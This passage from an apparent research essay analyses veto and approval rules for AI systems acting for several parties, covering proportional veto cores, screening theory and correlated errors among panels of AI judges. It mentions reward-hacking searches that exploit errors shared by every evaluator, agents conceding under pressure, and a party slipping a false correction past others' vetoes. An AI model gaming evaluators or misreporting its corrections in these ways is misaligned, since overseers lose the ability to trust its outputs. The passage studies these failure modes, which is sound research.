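The converse holds too. According to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, an option is in the core exactly when Moulin's token procedure can elect it. So when the core has several members, the order of turns can decide which one wins. Ianovski and Kondratev remove the order by letting all parties strike at once and at the same speed, as if each were eating its least favourite option. On the first menu, A and B finish the default after half a unit of time and then start on P. They finish P just as C finishes Q, so P and Q tie, and the parties still need a way to choose between them.

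### Why nobody can have more power than this

If each of three parties could block its worst of three options alone, no option would be left when their worst options all differed. This is a reason to deny C that power, even though C might reasonably want it. Moulin proved more generally that any rule that bases blocking power only on a coalition's size, and always leaves at least one option, must leave every option in the proportional veto core. If coalitions are to block more than this, the parties have to accept that sometimes no option will survive.

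The requirement that a coalition's members agree on which options are better is also hard to relax. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with two voters who rank three options in opposite orders, *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *b*, *a*. Each voter can block the option they rank last, which leaves *b*. Each also prefers one option to *b*, but not the same one. If they could block *b* together without agreeing on a better option, no options would be left.

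Even this limited protection of minorities can greatly reduce total welfare. Kizilkaya and Kempe model parties and options as points in a space, where a longer distance means a worse fit. A rule that uses only rankings has no information about these distances, so in the worst case even the best such rule without randomness picks an option whose total distance from the parties is three times the minimum. For an option in the proportional veto core, the worst case is 2*m* − 1 times the minimum, where *m* is the number of options, or 19 times with ten options.

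### Too weak for some catastrophes, too strong for some good outcomes

A single party can block an option only if there are more options than parties. With a thousand parties and 20 options, 50 parties who all rank an option last cannot block it by themselves, even if it would ruin them all. The core is also often large. Ianovski and Kondratev showed that when many parties rank a few options at random, the core contains half of the options on average.

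The proportional rule has this weakness because it uses only rankings. C has the same power over Q whether it scores Q at 10, as it does here, or at 29, just below the default. A threshold veto stops Q on the first menu because it uses the fact that C finds Q catastrophic, which the proportional rule does not. The proportional rule also lets A and B block P once R is available, although each scores P at 60 and neither is in any danger from it. A joins B only because of its errors about Q and R. If A ranked the options by its true scores, B could not block P alone.

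Proportional power also depends on how the options are counted. In the table below, a near-copy is an option that every party scores one point lower than the original.

| Menu | Can C alone block Q? | Proportional veto core | Acceptable set, thresholds at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, P, Q | no | P, Q | default, P |
| The same and a near-copy of P | yes | P | default, P, copy of P |
| The same and a near-copy of Q | no, only the copy | Q | default, P |
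| Default, P, Q, R | yes | R | default, P, R |
| Default, P, Q, R, S | yes | R, S | default, P, R, S |

Whoever writes the menu can decide between P and Q by listing one of them twice. The threshold veto is immune to this trick.

The number of parties also affects how many options survive. In an example by Ianovski and Kondratev, four voters choose among five options, any voter acting alone can block their last choice, and only one option survives. After a fifth voter joins, no voter can block anything alone, and four options survive. One of the three restored options had been blocked by a single voter, and the new voter ranks it second from the bottom.

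A veto rule that always leaves at least one option can still leave a bad one. Halpern and colleagues give a case with four options and three voters. The first voter approves of *b* and *c*, the second of *b* and *d*, and the third of *c* and *d*. Nobody approves of *a*, but each voter ranks it third, above the remaining option. Under the proportional rule, each voter blocks their last choice, which removes *d*, *c* and *b* and leaves only *a* in the core. If the options a voter disapproves of would be catastrophic for that voter, a threshold veto would leave nothing, while the proportional rule selects *a*, the only option that is catastrophic for everyone.

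### Unlimited options

The towns could run their reservoir on any of endlessly many schedules, and a language model can write endlessly many statements of compromise. Shares of the options then mean little until someone says how to measure them. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, measure them by probability. They fix a source of options, such as a language model with a given prompt, and let μ(*S*) be the probability that the next option from this source belongs to *S*. A coalition *T* blocks *x* with tolerance ε if all its members prefer everything in *S* to *x* and

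μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

With a tolerance of 0.05, a coalition of 30% of the parties must therefore agree that more than 75% of what the source produces is better than an option in order to block it. The *critical ε* of an option is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it. An option with a lower critical ε serves better as common ground.

Without a tolerance, the core can be empty again. Suppose there are infinitely many options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The source produces option *i* with probability 1/2^*i*, and everyone prefers higher numbers. All the parties together can then block any option in favour of the next one. With a tolerance ε of 0.05, they can block only the first four, because the options above 5 have a combined probability of 1/32, or about 0.03. Chooi and colleagues proved that the unblocked options always have a total probability of at least ε.

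They find one of these options with a procedure much like vote by veto. It draws a batch of options from the source, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and deletes that voter's least favourite remaining option until one is left. The number of draws needed grows roughly as 1/ε² and does not depend on the number of voters. No method can do much better in the worst case. If half of the voters prefer one option and half prefer another, the answer can depend on which of the two the source produces slightly more often, and detecting that difference takes many draws, just as detecting a slight bias in a coin takes many flips.

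Sampling an unblocked option is much easier than identifying it. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, about 60 draws are enough to include an unblocked option, but the formula for guaranteeing that the procedure will pick one out gives about 48,000.

In the experiments, far fewer were enough. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people, write one statement for each on a political topic, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The simultaneous version of vote by veto had an average critical ε of at most 0.0014 on all six topics. On abortion its average was 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for the Schulze rule, a method based on majority comparisons, and 0.0865 for plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first places wins. Plurality did worse than a randomly chosen statement, which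 averaged 0.0609 on abortion, and it also did worse than random choice on the other five topics.

The veto rule's lead is unsurprising, since critical ε measures what the rule is designed to achieve. The sampling result is more informative, because using only a fifth of the people and a fifth of the statements came very close to the result for all 100. The voters were simulated, but the rules came out in the same order on datasets of real rankings.

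The researchers also asked a language model to write a compromise itself, and the results suggest that this can't replace asking the parties. The model did fairly well for the mixed population. But when all the voters were conservatives and the model knew only that the topic was abortion, its statements averaged 0.2775 (lower is better), worse than a random statement at 0.1751. Vote by veto stayed at 0.0013.

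One of their examples shows how the choice of source affects the outcome. A language model drafts 100 statements for a group, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. The voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Habermas machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, would choose among such drafts with the Schulze rule. That rule treats the 99 interchangeable statements as one, so the insult wins. Under the proportional rule, a minority larger than 1% of the group can block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99% of the drafts.

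This protection depends on insulting drafts being rare. If 60 of the 100 drafts were insulting, the insulted group would have to exceed 60% of the voters to block all of them. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters and suggest a few candidates, including a model without the later training that tends to shift its politics. They also consider weighting each option by the voters' total utility for it, which makes popular options harder to block. But this weighting relies on a sum of scores, so one party's inflated score can again affect the result.

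### Combining a party's line with its share

Threshold vetoes depend on how bad an outcome is, but they may rule out every option. Proportional vetoes always leave at least one option in a finite menu, but they don't take account of how bad an outcome is. Dong and colleagues combine the two.

Their *Disapproval Veto Core* adds to Moulin's the condition that a party can help block an option only if that option falls below the party's own line. In the example with R, this returns P to the core, because A and B score P far above 20 and can no longer block it. The core then consists of the default, P and R, the same as the acceptable set. But the condition can only remove blocking power, so C still cannot block Q on the first menu, and the option that nobody approves of still wins in the case by Halpern and colleagues.

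The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* gives objectors more power when an option has fewer supporters. If *s*ₓ is the number of parties for whom *x* is on or above the line, a coalition of objectors *T* blocks *x* when

|*T*|/*s*ₓ > 1 − μ(*S*),

where μ(*S*) is again the share of the options that all its members prefer. An option without any supporters is out automatically. On the first menu, Q has two supporters, so C's power rises from 1/3 to 1/2. C needs more than 1 − 2/3, and it can now block Q. It still depends on the menu, though. If P and Q were the only options, C would need more than 1/2 and would be powerless again.

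In the worst case for a coalition of *s* objectors, everyone else supports the option, so *s*ₓ = *n* − *s* and the coalition can veto a share

*v*(*s*) = *s*/(*n* − *s*)

of the options. Among 100 parties, a coalition of 10 can veto 11% of them, 30 can veto 43%, and 45 can veto 82%. Moulin's rule would allow 10%, 30% and 45%. Small groups gain little, while groups close to half gain almost double, and an option to which more than half of the parties object never passes. Another objector who joins the group also cannot bring a blocked option back, as can happen under the Disapproval Veto Core.

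This is more power than Moulin's limit allows, so the rule must sometimes leave no option to choose, as it does with the three voters and four options. There it blocks *a* for lack of supporters and each of the others because one voter objects.

Across the five collections of cases, the Disapproval Veto Core passed at least one option that less than half of the people supported in 52 of the 319 cases with AI answers and in all the election, kidney and self-driving cases. In the elections, the least popular option it passed typically had 4% support. A plain majority threshold passed an option that some minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power in 37 of the 60 kidney cases and 50 of the cases with AI answers. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core passed neither kind of option in any case. Its definition guarantees this, so the data only add how often the simpler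 rules pass such options.

The kidney cases are the hardest test of whether a rule prevents catastrophes. Requiring everyone to accept the outcome would have ruled out every option in all of them. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core typically passed at least one option with only 51% support, so that option could have been unacceptable to almost half of the people.

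## When one party's veto stops a mistake in another's values

B and C judge outcomes by their own values and do not check whether A's values are correct. Their vetoes can still save A from its mistake, but only if the outcome A wrongly favours is also a catastrophe for B or C.

### Four conditions for stopping an outcome

C will stop a bad outcome that A favours by mistake if four conditions hold:

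1. The outcome harms something that C values.
2. C foresees the harm.
3. The harm brings C's score below its catastrophe threshold.
4. C casts its veto.

In the reservoir example, suppose the spring release floods a farming town's seedlings as well as the hatchery. The farming town's system will block the schedule if it predicts the flood, scores the result below 20 and objects, even if it has no information about the hatchery.

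Q meets all four conditions. R fails the first because it harms only A's people, so neither B nor C would veto it, no matter how well they could predict the future. Only A has a reason to veto R, but A scores it at 100.

A party with a veto can fail to foresee harm even when the harm falls on itself. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, simulated parties that share one published rule for accepting or rejecting items, while each holds private test records showing where the rule is wrong. In one test, the only change that all three parties would accept moved a limit into a range where one of them had no records. The change passed and broke as many cases as it fixed.

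Bargaining can stop the third condition from holding. Suppose the scores in the example did not already include compensation, and A could transfer points to C one for one. Transferring ten points would raise C's score for Q from 10 to 20, which is no longer below the threshold. A would still score Q at 88, far above its 60 for P, so it would have good reason to make the transfer even though Q would be a disaster for it. The side payments that Buchanan and Tullock valued can therefore remove the only veto that protects A.

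A party may also fail to use a veto when it has good reason to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which tests AI agents that act for one side, points out that an agent can leak nothing and still give way on price under pressure. It can also write a document that concedes what it withheld in conversation. A party may also choose not to object because objections reveal information. In one of O'Hare's tests, a party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that party's private limit at 37, when it was 38.

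If each of the four conditions holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones hold, C stops the mistake only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If B independently has the same chance, at least one of them stops it 65% of the time.

### Mistakes and honest differences look alike

C vetoes Q because Q really is bad for C. The veto would look the same if C's designers had made a mistake and Q's true score for C were 70. Either way, the others see one party refusing an outcome they like.

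The veto also gives A little reason to doubt itself, because A can correctly attribute it to a conflict of interest. A therefore keeps its score of 98 for Q and has the same blind spot when R comes up.

In O'Hare's simulation with noisy records, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 runs. O'Hare could separate mistakes from real conflicts by letting a veto stand only if a test house re-measured the disputed cases. But the simulation used the true answers as the re-measurement, so this remedy was bound to work. It is much less clear who could do the test house's job when the dispute is about values.

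Asking for reasons helps with some errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained their labels, then judged the explanations in a second round. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it now rejected all their own explanations for it. The other labels counted as honest disagreement. This method catches slips, but it would not catch A's score for R, because A would check the score against the same faulty values and confirm it.

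### Common concerns without common mistakes

A party can catch an error in A's values only if it cares about what A's designers left out and its own designers did not leave out the same thing. If the parties have no concerns in common, every harm to A is like R, and no one else has a reason to object. If they all have the same specified values, they all like whatever A likes, including what A likes by mistake.

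These two requirements pull against each other, because designers who want similar things may also overlook similar things. As a rough illustration, suppose B shares a fraction *s* of A's concerns, and that for each shared concern, the chance that B's designers repeated an omission of A's is also *s*. The chance that B values what A has overlooked is then

*s*(1 − *s*).

This is zero when *s* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25% when *s* is one half. The exact formula is arbitrary, but partial overlap is better than none or complete overlap whenever shared concerns come with shared mistakes.

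Adding parties raises the odds that at least one could object to the mistake. If ten other parties each have an independent 25% chance of being able to object, at least one could do so 94% of the time.

### Giving weight to one another's welfare

One way to stop R is to make B and C care about what happens to A's people. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) designed AI agents this way because the objectives people write for them are often incomplete. Their agent's reward adds a term for how well off others will be once it has finished, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". This doesn't require exact knowledge of what the others value. The agent uses several possible value functions, each with a probability, and can take their average, the worst case, or a version that counts only losses from the starting point.

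*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the coefficient with a garden. An agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and every step costs a point. The shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 points if anyone tramples them. An agent that gives Alice no weight walks through the garden, and one that gives her a weight of 1 goes around it. At a weight of 10, her loss counts as 200, so the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces Bob to take the longer way.

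The agent in this example knows how Alice feels about her flowers, whereas B may not know what A's designers left out. To see how much that matters, let B's new score for an outcome be

(1 − *c*) × B's own score + *c* × B's estimate of A's true score,

where *c* is the weight B gives to A. Suppose *c* is 0.7, and B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is right to score R at 100 and a 20% chance that R's true score is 0.

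| How B estimates A's true score for R | Estimate | B's new score for R |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A's specified score | 100 | 88.6 |
| Average over the possibilities | 80 | 74.6 |
| Count losses from the default, but not gains | 24 | 35.4 |
| Assume the worst possibility | 0 | 18.6 |

Only the worst-case version leads B to veto R. The first two versions make things worse because they strengthen B's support for R, which B had scored at 62. Concern for A must therefore mean concern for A's true welfare, which A's specified scores misrepresent. The version that counts only losses does not produce a veto either, but it changes B's preferences. If B has no doubts about A's score for P, B now scores P at 39, ahead of R.

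Even in the worst case, B's score for R would fall below 20 only if B gave A more than two thirds of the weight. It would be simpler to let B veto any outcome that it expects to be catastrophic for A's people, whatever B's own score. Both designs depend on B having considered that R might be a disaster. If B vetoes every outcome with a remote chance of harm, it will also block outcomes that A's people would welcome.

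This remedy departs from Wicksell's test, under which each taxpayer judged their own benefit. B would overrule A about what is good for A's people, and B could be the one who is wrong.

### A second veto for the people themselves

The other remedy leaves that judgement with A's people by giving them their own veto. The system that acts for them keeps its veto too, so either can block an outcome. A's people care about the hatchery whether or not the designers remembered it. If they understood what R would do to them, they would score it at 0 and veto it. Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who could only answer yes or no, would have a similar role.

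The veto can fail if the townspeople, who value the hatchery, don't realise that a particular schedule will flood it. Showing them the score of 100 would not help, because they need a description of the consequences. The system may predict the river's flow very well, but if it places no value on the hatchery, it might leave the flooding out of a summary. A forecast from another party, or from someone who doesn't rely on A's specified values, would be safer.

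A's people could also step in when their system has the right values but gives in to pressure, as the agents in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* can. But this adds another chance to reject something good.

### What independent screening can achieve

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz model how much protection each further veto adds. They start from the fact that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and they compare two ways of organising these people. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, so each screener has a veto. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough.

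If each of two screeners passes a project with probability *p*, independently of the other, then

hierarchy: *p*²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − *p*)².

The hierarchy passes fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. For example, if each screener passes 30% of bad projects and 95% of good ones, the hierarchy passes 9% of the bad and 90% of the good, while the polyarchy passes 51% of the bad and 99.75% of the good.

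With five parties that have the same pass rates, unanimity gives

bad outcomes passed: 0.3⁵ = 0.24%

good outcomes passed: 0.95⁵ = 77%.

A single party would let through more than a hundred times as many bad outcomes as unanimity would. But unanimity also blocks 23% of good outcomes, which hurts everyone who would have gained from them. If the people behind each of the five systems also held a veto, with the same pass rates, a good outcome would need ten approvals and would get them only 60% of the time.

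The calculation assumes the parties' errors are independent, and errors they share can undo most of the protection. It also assumes pass rates stay the same when more parties hold vetoes. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 version of the article, where screeners choose their standards, the best standard is laxer in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, partly because someone else will recheck each approval. If the five parties relaxed and each passed 40% of bad outcomes, unanimity would pass about 1% of them, four times as many as before.

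A third assumption, that an organisation's members have the same objectives and differ only in judgement, matters most for R. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) state it in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. Under this assumption, every member would recognise a bad project as bad if it had enough information. But B and C could have complete information about R and still approve it.

### How many approvals to require

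A group can also require some number of approvals between one and all. To find the best number, let *n* be the number of parties and *k* the number of approvals required. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, define the loss from a rule, in the terms used here, as

loss = false-rejection rate + *κ* × false-acceptance rate,

where

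*κ* = (probability that an outcome is bad / probability that it is good) × (loss from a false acceptance / loss from a false rejection).

Suppose one outcome in ten is bad, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a false acceptance does 90 times as much harm as a false rejection. Then *κ* is 10.

Raising the requirement from *k* to *k* + 1 approvals changes the decision only for outcomes that get exactly *k* approvals. The group used to accept these and now rejects them. This is worthwhile if the bad outcomes among them, weighted by *κ*, count for more than the good ones:

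*κ* × P(exactly *k* approvals | bad) > P(exactly *k* approvals | good).

With independent errors, both probabilities contain the same factor for the number of ways to choose *k* parties out of *n*. It cancels, so the stricter rule is better if

*κ* > (*p*_G / *p*_B)^*k* × ((1 − *p*_G) / (1 − *p*_B))^(*n* − *k*).

Here *p*_G and *p*_B are the probabilities that one party passes a good or a bad outcome. For five parties with *p*_G = 0.95 and *p*_B = 0.3, the choice between four approvals and five depends on whether

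*κ* > (0.95 / 0.3)⁴ × (0.05 / 0.7) ≈ 7.2.

The same formula gives the other boundaries:

| Rule | Bad outcomes passed | Good outcomes passed | Best if *κ* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 99.9% | 0.004 to 0.16 |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 97.7% | 0.16 to 7.2 |
| Unanimity | 0.24% | 77.4% | 7.2 to 318 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | above 318 |

Requiring unanimity instead of four approvals avoids another 2.8% of bad outcomes but gives up another 20% of good ones. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a bad outcome matters at least about seven times as much as getting a good one, after allowing for how common bad outcomes are.

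Suppose again that one outcome in ten is bad. If a false acceptance is as harmful as a false rejection, *κ* is 0.11 and a simple majority is best. If a false acceptance does ten times as much harm, *κ* is 1.1 and a four-of-five rule is best. Unanimity is best only when a false acceptance does about 65 times as much harm as a false rejection. Ordinary decisions, such as whether to move a release of water by a week, will rarely reach that ratio, but a decision on a schedule that could destroy a harbour might.

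For the worst catastrophes, even requiring unanimity is too lenient. If a false acceptance is 10,000 times as bad as a false rejection, *κ* is about 1,100 and the group should reject every proposal and keep the default, provided the default is safe. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some approval rule is worth using.

*κ* also depends on where the proposals come from. Sah and Stiglitz proved that a worse mix of projects calls for more approvals, and a strong search for high specified scores can produce such a mix. If the search raises the share of bad outcomes from one in ten to one in two, *κ* becomes nine times as large. A false acceptance then needs to be only about seven times as bad as a false rejection to justify unanimity.

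Sah and Stiglitz found that the best number of approvals to require grows more slowly than the size of the committee. With the pass rates above, unanimity beats the next strictest rule when *κ* exceeds 0.7 for three parties and about 2,300 for ten.

More reliable parties also need unanimity less, and it is most useful against catastrophes that are hard to recognise. If each of five parties approved only 5% of bad outcomes, requiring four approvals would be better than requiring five until *κ* reached about 6,900.

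### Experiments with AI judges

Panels of language models have shown the same trade-off. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed every possible panel from six models to judge 492 database queries written by AI. A panel accepted a query only if all its members called it correct. Some single models accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones, because each added judge could veto a query.

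*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that a rule between a single veto and a majority vote worked well when 14 models checked the output of other models. With a simple majority, the largest error across six sets of human-annotated output was 14.8%. Letting any four of the 14 models block an output reduced it to 2.8%. Finding that four was the best number required correctly labelled examples, which parties facing a new kind of catastrophe won't have.

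Li and Hai tested the loss formula on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. They estimated error rates on half of the items and used those rates to choose thresholds for the other half. Thresholds chosen as if errors were independent reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority voting, and allowing for correlated errors reduced it slightly more. The test covered only values of *κ* from 0.25 to 4, so it provides little evidence about catastrophic stakes.

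### Harm that falls on one party

The case for four of five depends on every party having a chance to notice the harm. Suppose instead that an outcome harms only some of the five parties. Each harmed party still approves it 30% of the time, and the others always approve it because it doesn't harm them.

| Parties harmed | Passed by unanimity | Passed by four of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% |
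| 2 | 9% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 3.1% |

A rule requiring approval from four of five parties does not protect a party that is harmed alone, because the other four supply all the approvals needed. In O'Hare's simulation, a change that harmed one party likewise passed under a two-of-three majority, with the votes of the two parties it did not affect.

Unanimity at least lets the harmed party defend itself, but only if its own values include what is being harmed. The 30% in the first row covers ordinary misjudgements. If A's designers have left the hatchery out of its values, A approves R every time, and so do the other four. In one of O'Hare's tests, which is close to this case, a party declared a false correction for its own items, and the correction passed every other party's private veto. The party then got 823,770 of its own cases wrong, and nobody else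 could see those errors.

Ordinary and catastrophic objections therefore call for different rules. If an outcome would only mildly disappoint a party, four approvals out of five may be enough, since being outvoted occasionally does little harm. If it would ruin a party, that party needs to be able to veto it alone. A catastrophe threshold combines both rules. C could block Q alone because it scores Q at 10, but it would need a second objector if it scored Q at 25.

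## Errors that every party accepts

A veto alone does not help a party that scores a disaster at 90. In the example, all three parties score S that high, although its true score for each is 0. This is a *shared error*, a specification error that makes the same bad outcome look acceptable to every party. It could happen at the reservoir if the designers of all three systems started from the same template, which left out the wells that the towns drink from. A schedule that watered every field but polluted the wells would then get a high score from every party.

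A bad outcome can also pass every veto without any party making a mistake. Suppose a schedule dries up a marsh downstream, and none of the three towns cares about the marsh or the families who fish there. All three systems will approve the schedule, even if their designers wrote down the towns' values perfectly. The families need a party of their own, or a rule that protects people outside the agreement.

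S ruins B and C as well as A, so any party that scored it correctly would veto it. One accurate party would therefore be enough to block S, and protection against it depends on how often all the parties misjudge it at the same time.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the error

The parties cannot find a shared error by studying their own scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in one line for panels of AI judges that score candidate responses. Leaving aside any constant offset, each judge's score is the response's quality *q* plus that judge's error *e*ᵢ. Now add any amount *h* to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

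(*q* + *h*) + (*e*ᵢ − *h*) = *q* + *e*ᵢ.

Every score stays the same, and so does everything that anyone could calculate from the scores, including sums, products, vetoes and the amount of disagreement. (The amount *h* can differ from one response to the next. Afrin and Shihab only require that it average zero over all candidates.)

S could therefore score 90, 90 and 90 because it is worth 90 to everyone, or because it is worth 0 and everyone overrates it by 90 points. A rule that rejects S because of its scores must also reject a truly excellent outcome with the same scores.

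Afrin and Shihab's judges all estimate the same quality, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. When parties have different values, even disagreement doesn't show that someone is wrong, because an outcome can really be worth 75 to B and 10 to C.

The proof does not rule out detecting these errors with knowledge from outside the scores. If the towns knew from decades of records that no schedule can merit a score above 80 for all three, they would have reason to doubt S's scores. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) reports a risk measure that partly separates wrong verdicts from right ones even when at least 80% of a panel of AI judges agree. The measure outperformed other methods on items with identical vote patterns, so it must use information beyond the votes.

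### How a search exploits the common part

Suppose that each judge's error is the sum of a common part *c*, which is the same for every judge, and an individual part *u*ᵢ, and that all these parts are independent. For *n* judges whose individual parts have the same variance, Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*) / *n*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*n* − 1) / *n*.

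As the panel grows, the individual parts of its members' errors cancel out in the average, but the common part stays. Disagreement depends only on the individual parts, so a panel can agree closely while all its members are badly wrong, or disagree widely while its average is close to the truth.

Taking the lowest score does not remove the shared error *c* either, because the lowest of the scores *q* + *c* + *u*ᵢ is *q* + *c* plus the lowest *u*ᵢ. Vetoes have the same weakness. A shared error of 70 points raises an outcome with a true score of 5 far above a threshold of 20 for every party, so none of them vetoes it.

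A search for high scores makes this worse, because a large common error is one way for an outcome to get a high score. Suppose the search compares *K* candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score will on average exceed its quality by at most

√(2*v* log *K*),

where *v* is the variance of the average error and log is the natural logarithm. The winner's quality can on average fall short of the best candidate's by at most twice as much. The proof assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve.

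For an illustration, let the common part have a variance of 100 (a typical error of 10 points) and each individual part a variance of 300 (about 17 points). The bound is then:

| Judges | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 53 | 74 |
| 30 | 23 | 39 | 55 |
| Unlimited | 21 | 37 | 53 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by only 41% from a thousand to a million. But adding judges cannot bring it below the value in the last row. The actual overstatement can be smaller than these upper limits, or larger if the errors have heavier tails, as in the harmful forms of Goodhart's law.

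Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five learned judges on 120 maths problems, with 32 candidate answers for each. Full panels chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, but the rule for combining the scores hardly mattered. Panels chose a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems when they used the lowest score and 10.0% when they used the average, a difference well within the margin of error. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The small model that wrote the candidates got only 3% of them right, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

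### Five parties that sometimes vote alike

The earlier calculation with five parties assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all five vote alike, as if one party were voting for all of them, and that otherwise they vote independently. Each party still passes 30% of bad outcomes and 95% of good ones. Unanimity now passes a bad outcome with probability

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 3.2%.

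This is about thirteen times the earlier figure of 0.24%, although the correlation between any two parties' votes is only 0.1. Looser rules lose less, because they offered less protection to begin with:

| Rule | Bad passed, independent | Bad passed, 10% alike | Good passed, independent | Good passed, 10% alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 17.7% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 5.8% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
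| All of five | 0.24% | 3.2% | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| All of ten | 0.0006% | 3.0% | 59.9% | 63.4% |

Doubling the number of parties from five to ten now lowers false acceptance only from 3.2% to 3.0%, while the share of good outcomes that pass drops from 79% to 63%. False acceptance stays above 3% however many parties join, because 3% is the 10% chance of voting alike times the 30% chance that the common vote is wrong.

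Shared errors also narrow the range of stakes for which unanimity is the best rule. Unanimity still becomes better than the four-of-five rule when *κ*, the weight on false acceptances, reaches 7.2, because exactly four approvals can occur only when the parties vote independently. But rejecting everything becomes the best choice once *κ* exceeds 0.791 / 0.0322, or about 25, instead of 318. Above that value, the parties should keep the default, provided it is safe, until they have better evidence than their own votes.

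### A common factor behind the votes

Most parties will vote neither independently nor in lockstep. Li and Hai model the cases in between by adding dependence to Sah and Stiglitz's account of screening. Each party's vote depends on a hidden number

*Z*ᵢ = √*ρ* × *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ε*ᵢ.

All parties share the factor *W*, while *ε*ᵢ is specific to party *i*. *W* and the *ε*ᵢ are independent standard normal variables. A party approves if its *Z*ᵢ falls below a cutoff set by its pass rate. The correlation *ρ* ranges from 0, where the parties vote independently, to just below 1, where they nearly always vote alike. *W* could represent how deceptive an outcome looks to systems with a particular kind of training.

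For any given value of *W*, the parties vote independently, and each approves with some probability *p*(*W*). Unanimity among *n* parties therefore passes a bad outcome with a probability equal to the average of *p*(*W*)ⁿ. This is greater than the average of *p*(*W*) raised to the power *n*, unless *p*(*W*) never varies. For example, suppose half of all bad outcomes fool each party 10% of the time, and the other half fool it 50% of the time. Each party still passes 30% of bad outcomes overall, but five parties together pass

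(0.1⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 ≈ 1.6%

of them instead of 0.24%. The very deceptive outcomes account for almost all of the failures.

With a correlation of 0.6, close to what Li and Hai measured between different AI models, requiring all five parties to agree would pass about 7.6% of bad outcomes and 85% of good ones. As the correlation approaches 1, those figures approach 30% and 95%, the rates for a single party.

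Majority voting has a similar limit. Li and Hai calculate how much error would remain if infinitely many judges, each right 80% of the time, decided by majority vote. Across most of the range of correlations they measured, between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error would remain.

### When a unanimous yes is a warning

Li and Hai let the correlation differ between good and bad outcomes. If the correlation is higher for bad outcomes, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval with one dissent. In their example, nine judges each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and approval by all nine is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by only eight.

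The vote-alike calculation makes the reason easier to see. Suppose that nine such judges vote independently on good outcomes, but that on bad ones there is a 10% chance that they all vote alike:

| Approvals | Probability if the outcome is good | Probability if it is bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of nine | 22.5% | 0.009% | about 2,400 to 1 |
| Nine of nine | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3 to 1 |

If nine judges each independently reject a quarter of good outcomes, they will seldom all approve one, but a bad outcome that fools all of them will get all nine votes. The contrast is extreme because the calculation treats the judges' errors as either independent or perfectly correlated, with nothing in between.

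Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find that more supporting evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion when a systemic failure is possible. They analyse this effect in archaeological and legal evidence and in tests of whether a number is prime.

The effect depends on judges who often reject good outcomes, so it does not arise with the five parties above, who each pass 95% of them. Even if these parties voted alike only on bad outcomes, five approvals would favour a good outcome by 24 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for four approvals. Li and Hai also measured only a small difference on average, with correlations of about 0.60 on bad items and 0.58 on good ones.

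Even where the effect is strong, accepting outcomes with eight approvals and rejecting those with nine would be a mistake, because a party could then get a bad outcome accepted by objecting to it. When the stakes are high, it is more sensible to look for further evidence before acting on unanimous approval.

### How often AI judges fail together

Li and Hai collected votes from 28 models on four tasks. The models checked claims against evidence, solutions to maths problems (half of which contained a planted arithmetic error), short computer programs, and answers to questions about common misconceptions. When the same model voted repeatedly on an item, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, so asking one model several times adds very little information. Models from the same family did not reliably share more errors than models from different families once the analysis accounted for their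 abilities and the task.

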